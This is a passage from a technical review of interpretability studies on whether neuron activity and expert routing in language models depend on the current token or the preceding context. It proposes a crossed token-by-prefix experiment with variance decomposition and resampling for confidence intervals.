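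These results pool all occurrences of a token, which can hide an effect of context. If "ed" went to one expert in half its occurrences and to another in the other half, its routing would look concentrated on two experts even if the context always determined which one. The plots come from only the third layer with experts, although the paper reports no significant differences between layers.

### Comparing versions of one program

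Hayashi and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 for a C function to sort a million integers. Wherever several next tokens were plausible, they copied the answer so far and continued each copy with a different token, then did the same with the new answers. After 30 minutes they had 851 complete programs, all from the same prompt and many with the same opening.

Hayashi and colleagues compiled the programs with optimisation turned off and grouped those that produced identical machine instructions. Of the 691 programs that compiled, 460 fell into the three largest groups. They then aligned the text of pairs of programs, because an extra comment in one program shifts every token after it, and compared the experts at matching positions.

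Two random sets of eight experts drawn from 256 share $8 \times 8/256 = 0.25$ experts on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.016. The observed values were all much higher. In this table, "same group" means that the two programs compiled to the same instructions.

| Layer | Same token, same group | Same token, different groups | Different tokens, same group | Different tokens, different groups |
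|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| All layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.179 | 0.175 |

A similarity of 0.649 corresponds to sharing about six of the eight experts, and 0.175 to sharing a little over two. Same-token similarity is highest in the first layer, where different-token similarity is lowest, and the gap narrows towards the middle of the network. Same-token similarity is higher in every layer, so the lines never cross, although Hayashi and colleagues call this a crossing pattern. They conclude that routing depends mainly on the token in early layers and clearly depends on context in the middle layers.

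The two same-token columns give the best evidence that context matters. For the same token, the average fell from 0.649 when the programs came from the same group to 0.483 when they came from different groups. Only the context or the position can change an individual token's experts. However, some of the drop may have come from programs in the same group sharing longer prefixes. If the comparison included positions before two programs diverged, the token and prefix were identical there, so the experts should have been too.

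### Keywords, identifiers and comments

Hayashi and colleagues also divided the same-group results by type of token.

| Token type | Same token (positions) | Different tokens (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 0.685 (23) | 0.171 (1,579) |
| Punctuation | 0.668 (4,856) | 0.152 (490) |
| Identifier | 0.653 (11,058) | 0.193 (7,112) |
| Operator | 0.627 (208) | 0.132 (8,835) |
| Whitespace | 0.594 (7,697) | 0.125 (7,409) |
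| Comment | 0.553 (49) | 0.107 (1,336) |
| Number | 0.522 (428) | 0.095 (799) |

Sharing a token made a large difference for every token type. The order of the types is less certain. Keywords have the highest value in the same-token column, which Hayashi and colleagues interpret as evidence that routing is most consistent at tokens fixed by the structure of the code. But that value is based on 23 positions, and it is only slightly higher than the value for punctuation, which is based on thousands.

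Identifiers, the names of variables and functions, have the highest different-token value, 0.193. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that context matters most at these names. That is doubtful, because programs in the same group differ only in comments and spacing. In the largest group, comments and blank lines made up 99.6% of the differences. Most of the 7,112 "identifiers" that differed were therefore probably ordinary words in comments, and many of the "operators" may have been part of comments too.

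### Whether the different-token figure measures context

The different-token figure includes the baseline overlap between unrelated positions, which the study doesn't measure. Every program answers the same prompt, so even pairs from different groups have closely related contexts. The 0.016 baseline assumes that the router chooses all experts equally often.

The router selects some experts far more often than others. In layer 14, where different-token similarity peaks, it selected one expert at 67% of positions and another at none. If expert $e$ is selected with probability $p_e$, two independent positions share $\sum_e p_e^2$ experts on average. The most frequently selected expert alone contributes $0.67^2$, or about 0.45, which is more than the total of 0.25 expected if all 256 experts were equally likely to be selected. If the other selections were spread evenly, the total would be 0.66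 and the chance Jaccard similarity would be at least 0.043.

The true chance similarity is higher, because the other experts weren't selected equally often either. If four more were selected as often as the first, it would be about 0.17, not far below the 0.223 observed in that layer. But an expert could be selected often in this experiment because it is useful for C code, in which case its frequent selection is an effect of context. Distinguishing such experts from those that are selected often for any text would require testing unrelated prompts.

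Other models do have experts that are popular across subjects. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked experts by their average routing weight in nine subject areas of MMLU. In each of three models, the top experts for different areas had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87. This similarity can't serve as a baseline for Hayashi and colleagues' results, because averaging over a subject hides variation between questions. The measurements also came from the last token of each prompt, which may often have been the same.

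Unrelated texts can also converge on the same experts in particular layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. While reading them, the model routed both texts to nearly identical experts in the later layers. The routing diverged once it began to answer the question. A non-reasoning model, ERNIE-4.5, showed no comparable convergence. The baseline for expert overlap therefore has to come from the model under study and from the same stage of processing.

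The study by Hayashi and colleagues contains some evidence that popularity doesn't fully explain the similarity in expert routing. They followed 20 pairs of programs from the point where each pair split. Similarity between different tokens fell from 0.257 just after the split to 0.086 after 200 tokens, and similarity between identical tokens fell from 0.578 to 0.294. Experts that are popular everywhere would keep similarity up at any distance from the split, so the decline suggests that recent shared text had raised it.

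If the mix of token types stayed the same, popularity could account for at most 0.086 of the initial 0.257. That 0.086 also includes any lasting effect of the shared prompt. The mix may have changed, however, because these programs often ended in long comments, which had low similarity throughout.

### Tests that hold the token or the context fixed

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) was an early reply to *OpenMoE*. The researchers tested whether words that people judged similar were also routed similarly in Switch Transformer, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Adding the surrounding text raised the correlation between human judgments and routing similarity from 0.28 to 0.38 in the encoder, but only from 0.21 to 0.23 in the decoder. Most current language models have only a decoder,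 so the smaller increase is more relevant to them, but the decoders with 64 or 128 experts did respond to context.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran two more controlled tests on six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. In the first, the same word appeared in two sentences, with either the same meaning or different meanings. In the second, the sentence stayed the same and another word replaced the target, either a close equivalent or one with a different meaning. They corrected for chance with

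$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

where $o$ is the number of experts shared, $k$ the number selected and $N$ the total. This correction also assumes equally popular experts, but comparing two conditions in the same model should remove most of that problem.

Overlap was higher in every model when the word's meaning stayed the same. The difference was a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, and it tended to be largest in the middle layers. This comparison measures the effect of the word's meaning, which is only part of the effect of context. Two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense can still differ in every other word, and any effect of those other words is present in both conditions.

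Individual examples show larger context effects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put "apple" in an everyday sentence and in one about programming, and found that the experts overlapped heavily in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b but less in later ones. They suspect OpenMoE's contrary result reflects too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the routing of "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central". The Jaccard similarity was 0.143 in the first two layers it reports and 0.333 in the third, so the two uses shared a quarter and then half of their experts. The overlap rose with depth in this case, but the comparison covers only one word in one pair of phrases.

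### How much of the token the router can read

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a small network to identify a token from the experts it was routed to in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. The network identified 63.1% of tokens correctly from a vocabulary of about 201,000, so routing must carry a lot of information about the token. Context could still affect routing, because a token that took ten different routes in ten contexts would be identifiable if no other token took those routes. They also split their text into 32-token pieces, which gave distant context little chance to affect routing.

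Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, explain where the token's influence is likely to be weak. A router responds only to the part of the residual stream that lies along its own weight rows, so they split each vector into

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The second part can't affect the choice of experts in that layer. In all six models studied, the token's identity was mainly in this part. The part the router could read contained almost none of it in the middle layers, and more in the earliest and final layers. This fits Nuriyev and Kulp's high accuracy, since they used every layer.

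Ye and colleagues also tracked how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes the colon. The routes were visibly different in Python type annotations, before explanations and in times of day. Since the token was the same in each case, context must have produced the difference.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly similar result in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, but their test didn't hold the current token fixed. They compared a Qwen model's expert routing as it predicted the marker that ends its answer, and fewer than 5% of the nearest matches came from a different maths problem. The model hadn't yet read the marker, so the current token was the one before it, which could differ between problems.

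### The same tokens in different subjects

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) is the most useful complement to Hayashi and colleagues' study because it compares unrelated contexts in the same model. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues scored neurons inside the experts of six models on nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. A neuron's score combines its activation, its expert's routing weight and the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They compared the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons for different samples of text.

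To control for vocabulary, they repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every sample. This left six to eleven distinct tokens, which made up 9% to 16% of all positions.

| Share of top neurons in common | Same kind of text | Different kinds of text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, all tokens | 66.2% | 19.5% | 46.7 points |
| Qwen3.5, shared tokens only | 72.7% | 30.5% | 42.2 points |
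| OLMoE, all tokens | 74.3% | 23.7% | 50.7 points |
| OLMoE, shared tokens only | 85.7% | 48.2% | 37.4 points |

Using the same tokens made different kinds of text more alike, so the token matters. But at least 74% of the gap remained in every model, and 90% in Qwen3.5, which is strong evidence that context affects which neurons contribute most. The tokens could still explain some of the remaining gap, because Zhou and colleagues matched which tokens occurred but not how often. If one sample had mostly commas and another mostly full stops, their top neurons could differ without any context effect.

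They also tested whether the router alone could explain the differences between kinds of text. If the neurons within each expert kept the same ranking in every kind of text, the overlap in Qwen3.5 would be 31.2%. The observed overlap was 19.5%, so the ranking inside the selected experts changed too. This test used all tokens, so differences in vocabulary may account for part of the change.

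## How the experiments compare, and a design that separates the causes

The seven studies each changed something different, so they answer different questions. The table covers the main experiment in each.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Measure | Model | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass test, Liu and colleagues | Which components were on | Token and prefix | Model's predictions | OPT-30B, 66B and 175B | Whether a small set is enough |
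| Flocking, Dong and colleagues | The whole text | Only the number of neurons selected | Jaccard similarity of top-$k$ sets, one per text | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | Differences between texts, from any cause |
| Activation inertia, Ma and colleagues | Whether earlier tokens were present | Current token | Heat maps, without figures | Not stated for the maps | Context effect, mixed with position |
| CLADA, Yang and colleagues | The first 25–50% of the text | At least the last 1,024 tokens | CKA and cosine similarity | Llama 3 8B, layer 15 | Effect of distant context |
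| Truncation, Foote and colleagues | Number of earlier tokens | Current token | One neuron's activation | Six-layer SoLU model | Context effect where a neuron is most active, mixed with position |
| Weight analysis, Gibson | The surrounding text | Current token ("the") and position | Six heads' contribution to a neuron's input | GPT-2 Small, first layer | Context effect on the input |
| Expert routing, Hayashi and colleagues | The token and the program so far | The prompt | Jaccard similarity of expert sets | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Token effect, and context effect among similar programs |

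None of the experiments varied the token and the prefix independently across unrelated texts, so they can't measure the interaction between the two or establish which matters more.

Two of the studies contain part of what such a test needs. To check predictions made from the weights, Gibson replaced one token in a text with "the" and ran the model, then did the same at every other position, starting from the original text each time. Comparing different texts at the same position shows the effect of context with the token held constant, but only for one token and one layer.

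Hayashi and colleagues did the reverse when they forked a program. At the fork, the prefix is identical and only the token differs. Their published figures don't isolate this position. The first point on their curve includes some same-token pairs, which can't occur at the fork, and only 20 pairs of completed programs came from the same fork. But anyone with the recorded routing data could calculate the token effect directly.

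### Why the results seem to disagree

Two studies of the same model, Qwen3.5, appear to reach opposite conclusions. In the routing study, sharing a token made a large difference and sharing a program made a smaller one. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that 90% of the gap between same-subject and cross-subject overlap remained when they used only tokens that occurred in every sample.

These results are compatible because the studies varied the token and the context by very different amounts, and a factor that hardly varies in an experiment can't have a large effect in it. In the routing study, all the programs were responses to one prompt, so their contexts were similar, but their tokens ranged from brackets to English words. Zhou and colleagues used contexts ranging from medicine to code, but the only tokens shared across them were a handful of very common ones.

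The two studies also report similar-looking numbers that aren't directly comparable. The routing study gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.649 for the same token in equivalent programs, and Zhou and colleagues give an overlap of 66.2% for the same kind of text. That overlap is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of 0.662/(2 − 0.662), or about 0.49. Zhou and colleagues also compare neurons pooled over 64 documents, whereas the routing study compares experts at single positions.

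Some differences come from the choice of layer. CLADA's measurements come from layer 15 and Gibson's from the first, and within the routing study the first layer looks much more dependent on the current token than the middle ones. The kind of attention may matter less. Of the 40 layers in Qwen3.5, 30 use linear attention, which needs less compute, and 10 use full attention, but Hayashi and colleagues found no significant difference in routing similarity between the two groups.

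The definition of an active neuron can also reverse a conclusion about how much different kinds of text share. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons, different kinds of text had 8.5–12.6% of them in common, depending on the model. When they selected the top 6.25%, the overlap rose to 15.2–23.7%, but it fell relative to random selection, from roughly 8–13 times chance to 2.4–3.8 times.

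A few disagreements would probably remain after all these corrections. *OpenMoE* claims that routing is independent of context, and Ma and colleagues claim that context outweighs the token. Both claims are much stronger than the evidence for them, and a better experiment could show that either is wrong.

### Choosing the tokens and prefixes

A crossed design runs every token after every prefix. The first step is to choose the tokens and prefixes before looking at any activations, because choosing texts in which a neuron is strongly active biases the result.

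The tokens should include several each of common function words, nouns, verbs, punctuation marks and word fragments. With only one of each type, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a particular token from the effect of its type. Each item must be a single token in the model's vocabulary.

The prefixes should include several on each topic, drawn from unrelated sources, to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of one particular text. They should also vary in format. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with text-generation tasks within the same content or language category. The top neurons for the two formats overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 67% for two samples of multiple-choice questions and 61% for two samples of generation tasks. If an experiment used news for one topic and exam questions for another, a format effect could therefore look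 like a topic effect.

A reasonable start would be 40 tokens and 40 prefixes, which make 1,600 inputs.

### Running the grid

Every prefix should have the same length, for example 511 tokens, so that the measured token is always at position 512. This removes the shift in position that complicates truncation and the 13 edited sentences. Repeating the grid with prefixes of 127 and 2,047 tokens would test whether the result depends on prefix length.

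Fixing the position doesn't remove all variation between nearby positions. Important neurons in the reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied became highly active about every 20 tokens, and two prefixes of equal length can end at different points in such a cycle. Cutting several prefixes from each source text, a few tokens apart, would show how much this matters.

Every prefix should begin with the same token, preferably the beginning-of-sequence marker if the model normally uses one, because the first position is often an attention sink. CLADA replaced text starting from its first token, so the opening token also changed unless a marker came before it.

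The grid takes little compute to run because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. The model can process each prefix once, store its attention keys and values, and then process each of the 40 tokens separately after it. This takes 22,040 token positions, compared with 819,200 if the model processes every input from the beginning.

The experimenter records the activation of every neuron in every layer at the last position, along with its input before the activation function. In a gated layer, this means recording the gate value, the up value and their product. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experimenter also records the router's choices.

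Each input has exactly one measured position, so no alignment is necessary. Hayashi and colleagues could align only about 26% of positions between programs, and the aligned positions may not be typical of the rest.

Pairs of inputs that differ in both token and prefix give the baseline that most of the existing studies lack, and the grid already contains them. Its 1,600 inputs form 1,216,800 such pairs, along with 31,200 that share only the token and 31,200 that share only the prefix.

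Mixture-of-experts models need a further baseline, because two sets of neurons will overlap just by coming from the same experts. Zhou and colleagues calculated this baseline by drawing neurons at random while keeping the number from each expert the same. When 6.25% of neurons were selected, the real overlap between two samples of the same kind of text was 22 to 40 percentage points above this baseline, depending on the model. The overlap therefore depended on which neurons mattered within each expert as well as on which experts were used. The same calculation would work for pairs in the grid.

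The final step is to repeat the analysis with different definitions of silence. For a ReLU model, the natural definition is an activation of exactly zero. For a SwiGLU model, it would be sensible to use several fixed thresholds and several values of $k$. If the token matters more than the prefix under one definition and less under another, the answer should include both results.

### Tokens that don't fit their prefixes

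Pairing every token with every prefix produces some strange text, such as "formaldehyde" after "She kissed him on the". A model might respond to the strangeness itself, for instance with neurons that activate at any unexpected token. This response would appear in the results as an interaction between token and prefix, although it might be rare in ordinary text.

Gibson's test had the same problem, because it inserted "the" at the measured position even where no article could go. The problem probably mattered less there, because the test measured what six first-layer attention heads gathered from the text, and those heads respond only weakly to the current token.

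One way to avoid implausible text is to build several smaller grids. In one, every prefix would end just before a noun and all 40 tokens would be nouns. In another, the prefixes would end where a sentence could stop or continue, and the tokens would be punctuation marks and conjunctions. Within each grid, every pairing would be at least grammatical.

Deleting the implausible pairs from a large grid is riskier. If nouns remain after some prefixes and verbs after others, some of the variation could come from either the token or the prefix, and the data can't show which. It is better to keep the full grid, record the probability the model gives to each token after each prefix, and check whether the interaction is concentrated in the improbable pairs.

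### How close the substitution comes to the token

"Context" includes both the previous word and a sentence three pages back, and an experiment can change either one alone. To separate their effects, the experimenter can give all the prefixes the same last $m$ tokens and vary only the text before them. With $m = 0$, everything between the opening token and the current token differs. Increasing $m$ to 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 shows how the context effect shrinks as the changed text moves further away.

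The existing studies would fall at different points on that curve. CLADA tested only the distant end. Yang and colleagues considered measuring the first token after the replaced opening, right next to the new text, but chose token 2,049 and acknowledged that this could make the effects of surprisal and entropy harder to measure.

An effect that disappears at $m = 5$ may have little to do with topic or meaning, because many words consist of several tokens that the model has to combine to identify the word. If the current token is "idae", for example, the tokens just before it determine whether the word names a lizard family or a beetle family. In most texts, an effect that remains at $m = 128$ must come from before the current sentence.

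The shared ending has to make sense after every prefix, which is easier for "He paused and then said" than for a technical phrase. Using several endings would keep the result from depending on one. The ending's tokens attend to the earlier text, so they carry information about it by the time the model reaches the current token. The test therefore measures how far back the changed words are, whether they affect the neuron directly or through the ending.

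### An invented example: how much of the overlap is baseline

Suppose that a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 100 are active at each position. All the numbers in this example are invented. On average, two inputs have the following number of active neurons in common:

| Pair of inputs | Active neurons in common | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same token, different prefixes | 60 | 60/140 = 0.43 |
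| Same prefix, different tokens | 40 | 40/160 = 0.25 |
| Both different | 30 | 30/170 = 0.18 |

The same-prefix pairs have a similarity of 0.25, which is 50 times the chance level for random sets, about 0.005. A researcher who measured only these pairs might conclude that the prefix has a very strong effect.

But inputs with nothing in common already share 30 neurons, which is three quarters of the overlap between inputs with the same prefix. Having the same prefix adds only 10 neurons to this baseline, while having the same token adds 30.

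This comparison is easier to make with the number of shared neurons than with Jaccard similarity. Adding 10 shared neurons to 30 raises the Jaccard similarity by 0.07, while adding 10 to 60 would raise it by 0.11.

### An invented example: a neuron with three equal causes

The overlaps describe a whole layer. For a single neuron, the grid allows a more detailed analysis, which divides its variation between the token, the context and their interaction. If $h_{tc}$ is the neuron's input or activation for token $t$ after prefix $c$, then

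$$h_{tc} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_c + \gamma_{tc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the whole grid, and $\alpha_t$ is how far the average for token $t$ is above or below it. In the same way, $\beta_c$ is the deviation for prefix $c$. Whatever remains is the interaction, $\gamma_{tc}$. When every token appears after every prefix, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)$$

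An invented example pairs two tokens with two prefixes. The neuron's input is +1 at "bank" after a text about rivers and −1 for the other three pairings. The four values average −0.5 and split as follows.

| Pairing | Average | Token | Context | Interaction | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" after river text | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "bank" after other text | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
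| Other token after river text | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Other token after other text | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

Each of the three parts is always +0.5 or −0.5, so each has a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 0.75, and the token, the context and the interaction each account for a third of it. Applying a ReLU gives activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, whose variance splits in the same proportions.

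There is therefore no single answer to whether the token or the context makes this neuron silent, because the change needed to activate it depends on the input the experimenter starts with. The same was true of the similar neuron in the discussion of deletion tests.

The shares also depend on which tokens and prefixes the experimenter chose. Here is the same neuron in larger grids that contain different proportions of "bank" and of river texts:

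| Inputs with "bank" | Inputs with river text | Token | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |

The neuron is the same in every row, so a figure such as "the token explains 47% of the variation" depends partly on the sample of tokens and prefixes. Two careful experiments could disagree for this reason alone. This is another reason to choose tokens and prefixes that resemble the text the model normally processes, and to publish the lists of both.

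The first example can be split in the same way, using only its overlaps. Mark each neuron as 1 when it is active and 0 when it is silent. If a neuron is active in a fraction $\mu$ of all inputs, it is active in both members of an unrelated pair with probability $\mu^2$. If its activity also depends on the token, same-token pairs agree more often, and the increase equals $\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$. Adding this up over all the neurons in the layer gives

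$$\text{token} = o_t - o_0, \qquad \text{context} = o_c - o_0, \qquad \text{interaction} = a - o_t - o_c + o_0$$

where $a$ is the number of active neurons at a position, and $o_t$, $o_c$ and $o_0$ are the average overlaps for pairs with the same token, the same prefix and neither. With the invented numbers, the token accounts for 30, the context for 10, and the interaction for 100 − 60 − 40 + 30 = 30. The interaction is as large as the token's own share, which the three Jaccard values on their own would not have suggested.

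The best way to describe a whole layer is to calculate each neuron's shares separately and look at their distribution. The layer's totals would be the same whether every neuron depended equally on the token and the context, or half the neurons depended only on the token and half only on the context. Neurons that are silent throughout the grid have no variation to divide, so the experimenter should count them separately.

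### Uncertainty when tokens and prefixes repeat

The grid of 1,600 inputs gives nearly 1.3 million pairs, but they come from only 40 tokens and 40 prefixes. A single unusual prefix affects 40 inputs and tens of thousands of pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

Suppose that the experimenter averages some measurement over a grid of $N_t$ tokens and $N_c$ prefixes. The variance of that average is

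$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{N_t} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{N_c} + \frac{\sigma_{tc}^2}{N_t N_c}$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to the token, the context and the interaction. If all three are equal, the true standard error for a 40 × 40 grid is about five times the one from a formula that assumes 1,600 independent inputs.

The formula also helps in choosing how many tokens and prefixes to use. Both 1,000 tokens with 10 prefixes and 100 tokens with 100 prefixes make 10,000 inputs, but if the token and prefix variances are equal, the estimate from the 100-by-100 grid has a fifth of the variance.

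A practical way to get confidence intervals is to resample the tokens and the prefixes, leaving the individual inputs intact:

1. Draw 40 tokens at random from the list of 40, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 40 prefixes in the same way.
3. Recalculate the overlaps and variance shares from the inputs where the drawn tokens and prefixes meet.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

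If a token appears twice, the experimenter must not count its two copies as a pair with different tokens, and the same applies to prefixes. If several prefixes come from one article or topic, the experimenter should draw whole articles or topics, because texts from the same source tend to resemble each other.

Several existing studies reuse their texts in this way. Dong and colleagues compared every pair of WikiText samples, so each sample contributed to many comparisons. CLADA's 12,000 observations come from six versions of each of 2,000 text pairs. The routing study's 11,058 identifier positions are summed over pairs of programs, so the same position in a program can be counted many times.

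Neurons aren't independent observations either. In their small model, Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons that responded to nearly the same tokens in nearly the same contexts. A test that treated the thousands of neurons in a layer as independent would count some evidence twice.

Running a model twice on the same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so $\gamma_{tc}$ is a real interaction, without the measurement noise of an ordinary experiment. Testing whether context has any effect at all is therefore not very informative, because a single pair of prefixes that changes a neuron's activation by more than rounding error shows that it does. The intervals are for estimating the size of the effect and how well it generalises to other tokens and texts.

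They don't cover other models, so the experiment needs several, including at least one with exact zeros, such as Nemotron-H-8B, and a recent SwiGLU model. The chat version of a model already tested might add little. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance hardly changed from one post-training checkpoint to the next, with median correlations of 0.997 to 0.998, compared with 0.842 to 0.939 between pre-training checkpoints. Small changes could still add up over a long post-training run.

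### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses make different predictions about the three overlaps. The numbers below are again based on 100 active neurons per position and, except in the first row, an invented baseline of 30.

| Hypothesis | Same token | Same prefix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same neurons are active for every input | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the token matters | 100 | 30 | 30 |
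| Only the prefix matters | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Half the variation is in neurons that follow the token, half in neurons that follow the prefix | 65 | 65 | 30 |
| Only the particular pairing matters | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If each neuron is counted only as active or silent, the fourth row is the only case in which both factors matter without interacting. A neuron whose state depends on both the token and the prefix must show some interaction, because adding two separate effects would require at least three levels. Also measuring the input before the activation function would show whether the interaction was already there or arose only when the neuron crossed its threshold.

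Real layers will fall between the rows, probably in different places at different depths. The strong form of contextual sparsity, in which context helps select the active neurons, predicts a same-token overlap clearly below 100. Ma and colleagues' claim about inertia is stricter, since it requires the same-prefix overlap to exceed the same-token overlap. If *OpenMoE* is right, two inputs with the same token will go to almost the same experts, whatever their prefixes.

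Flocking needs a further check because it concerns tokens throughout a text. If context causes it, inputs with the same prefix should share clearly more neurons than unrelated inputs, even when their current tokens are of completely different types. Most of that excess should remain when all the prefixes end in the same 32 or 128 tokens, since a pattern that runs through a whole text can't depend only on the last few words. If the excess disappears, the streaks in the plots are more likely to come from neurons that are active on most text, or from local phrases that recur.

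## What the results mean for interpreting model internals

Most interpretability researchers want to know what a neuron represents, or which neurons produce a certain behaviour, and don't set out to separate the effect of the token from that of the preceding context. They usually work from a limited set of texts, so if a neuron's activity depends on the pairing of token and context, their conclusions may not hold for other texts.

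### Labels based on top-activating text

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and describing what those texts have in common. If they label it only by the word where its activation peaks, they can miss the context it depends on. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active at "return" only in Go code. The label "return" would not explain why the neuron is silent at that word in other contexts.

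A neuron's label can name both the current token and the preceding context. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose automatic label names the token "is" in text that refers to state capitals. They found it by tracing how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling this neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

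That shows the neuron matters for these questions, but it doesn't test the label. Two substitutions would test it. The first keeps "is" and replaces the text about capitals with an equally long text about another topic, such as cooking. If the label is right, the neuron should fall silent. The second keeps the text about capitals and replaces "is" with "was" or "remains". If the neuron stays active, the label should mention only the topic.

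Labels based on the strongest activations can also miss what a neuron does at more moderate ones. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits each neuron's weights into components, describes each component separately and combines the descriptions. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, an AI judge chose these combined descriptions over labels optimised on top-activating text in 63–69% of comparisons. Against another baseline that also used top-activating text, they nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. Even the 500th text is probably near the top of a neuron's range, so we know little about how well either kind of label describes weak activations.

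### Silence as evidence

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The phrases have the same length and the same last word, so any difference in activation at "cabinet" comes from the context. At the last word, one neuron in layer 14 had an average activation of 2.88 for plural subjects and −0.06 for singular ones. A researcher who tested only singular subjects would find this neuron silent every time and might conclude that it had nothing to do with verb agreement.

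A silent neuron also doesn't mean that the model lacks the corresponding information. Yao and colleagues found ten neurons that respond to plural nouns at the subject itself. One of them averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns, so you can't tell from its silence whether the word is a singular noun like "key" or not a noun at all, like "quickly". The model still represents singular subjects in other neurons. Another layer 14 neuron averaged 1.67 at the end of phrases with singular subjects and −0.05 at the end of those with plural ones.

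For the seven usually active neurons in *Darkness Visible*, which are in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, silence is the more informative state. They are active at about 80–90% of tokens, and for the one at 88.4% the information in each state is

$$-\log_2 0.884 \approx 0.18 \text{ bits (active)}, \qquad -\log_2 0.116 \approx 3.1 \text{ bits (silent)}$$

A label for such a neuron should describe where it is silent. One of the seven is active at 79.2% of tokens, including dollar signs, dates and names, but at only 1.8% of occurrences of "natural" and 3.1% of occurrences of "social". Since it is silent at almost every occurrence of "natural", whatever the preceding text, the token seems to be the main cause of that silence. In the Pythia example, however, the neuron's silence depended on the prefix.

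The seven neurons are also informative as a group. *Darkness Visible* measured how the last feed-forward layer changed the probability of the correct next token. When all seven neurons were active, as they were at 38% of tokens, the layer lowered this probability by 2.0 percentage points on average. When all seven were silent, the layer raised the probability by 18.7 points. However, all seven were silent at only 206 of the 204,800 tokens, and the model was already less certain there, so the layer had more room to raise the probability.

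The high activity rates depend partly on the paper's definition of an active neuron, which is one whose activation has an absolute value above 0.1. With GELU, a neuron with a pre-activation between about −1.5 and −0.25 counts as active. The plural neuron that averaged −0.11 on singular nouns would usually count as active on them too. Some of the 80–90% may therefore be weak negative activations that other researchers would treat as silence. The results also come from one small model reading Wikipedia articles.

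### What to replace an activation with

To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers replace its activation and see how the model's output changes. They usually replace it with zero, with its average over some dataset, or with its value on another input. For the layer 14 neuron that responds to plural subjects, these options give:

| Replacement | Singular subject (normally −0.06) | Plural subject (normally 2.88) | Question it answers |
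|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | What does the neuron add, compared with being silent? |
| Average over both kinds of subject | 1.41 | 1.41 | Does it matter how this activation differs from the average? |
| Value under the other prefix | 2.88 | −0.06 | Does the change of context affect the output through this neuron? |

Setting the neuron to zero after a singular subject changes almost nothing, because the neuron is already silent. The neuron promotes plural verbs when it is active, so its silence may still be necessary for the model to predict "is". Raising its activation from −0.06 to 2.88 tests this directly.

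Using the average has a different drawback, because it partly activates the neuron after a singular subject, perhaps to a level that rarely occurs with either kind of subject. The average also depends on the dataset. If it were taken over singular subjects alone, it would be −0.06 and would again change nothing. Arora and colleagues point out that zero can be unrealistic too, if the neuron is rarely near zero in normal use.

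Yao and colleagues used averages and swaps on a group of 18 neurons and one attention head. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as

$$G = \log\frac{P(\text{correct verb})}{P(\text{other verb})}$$

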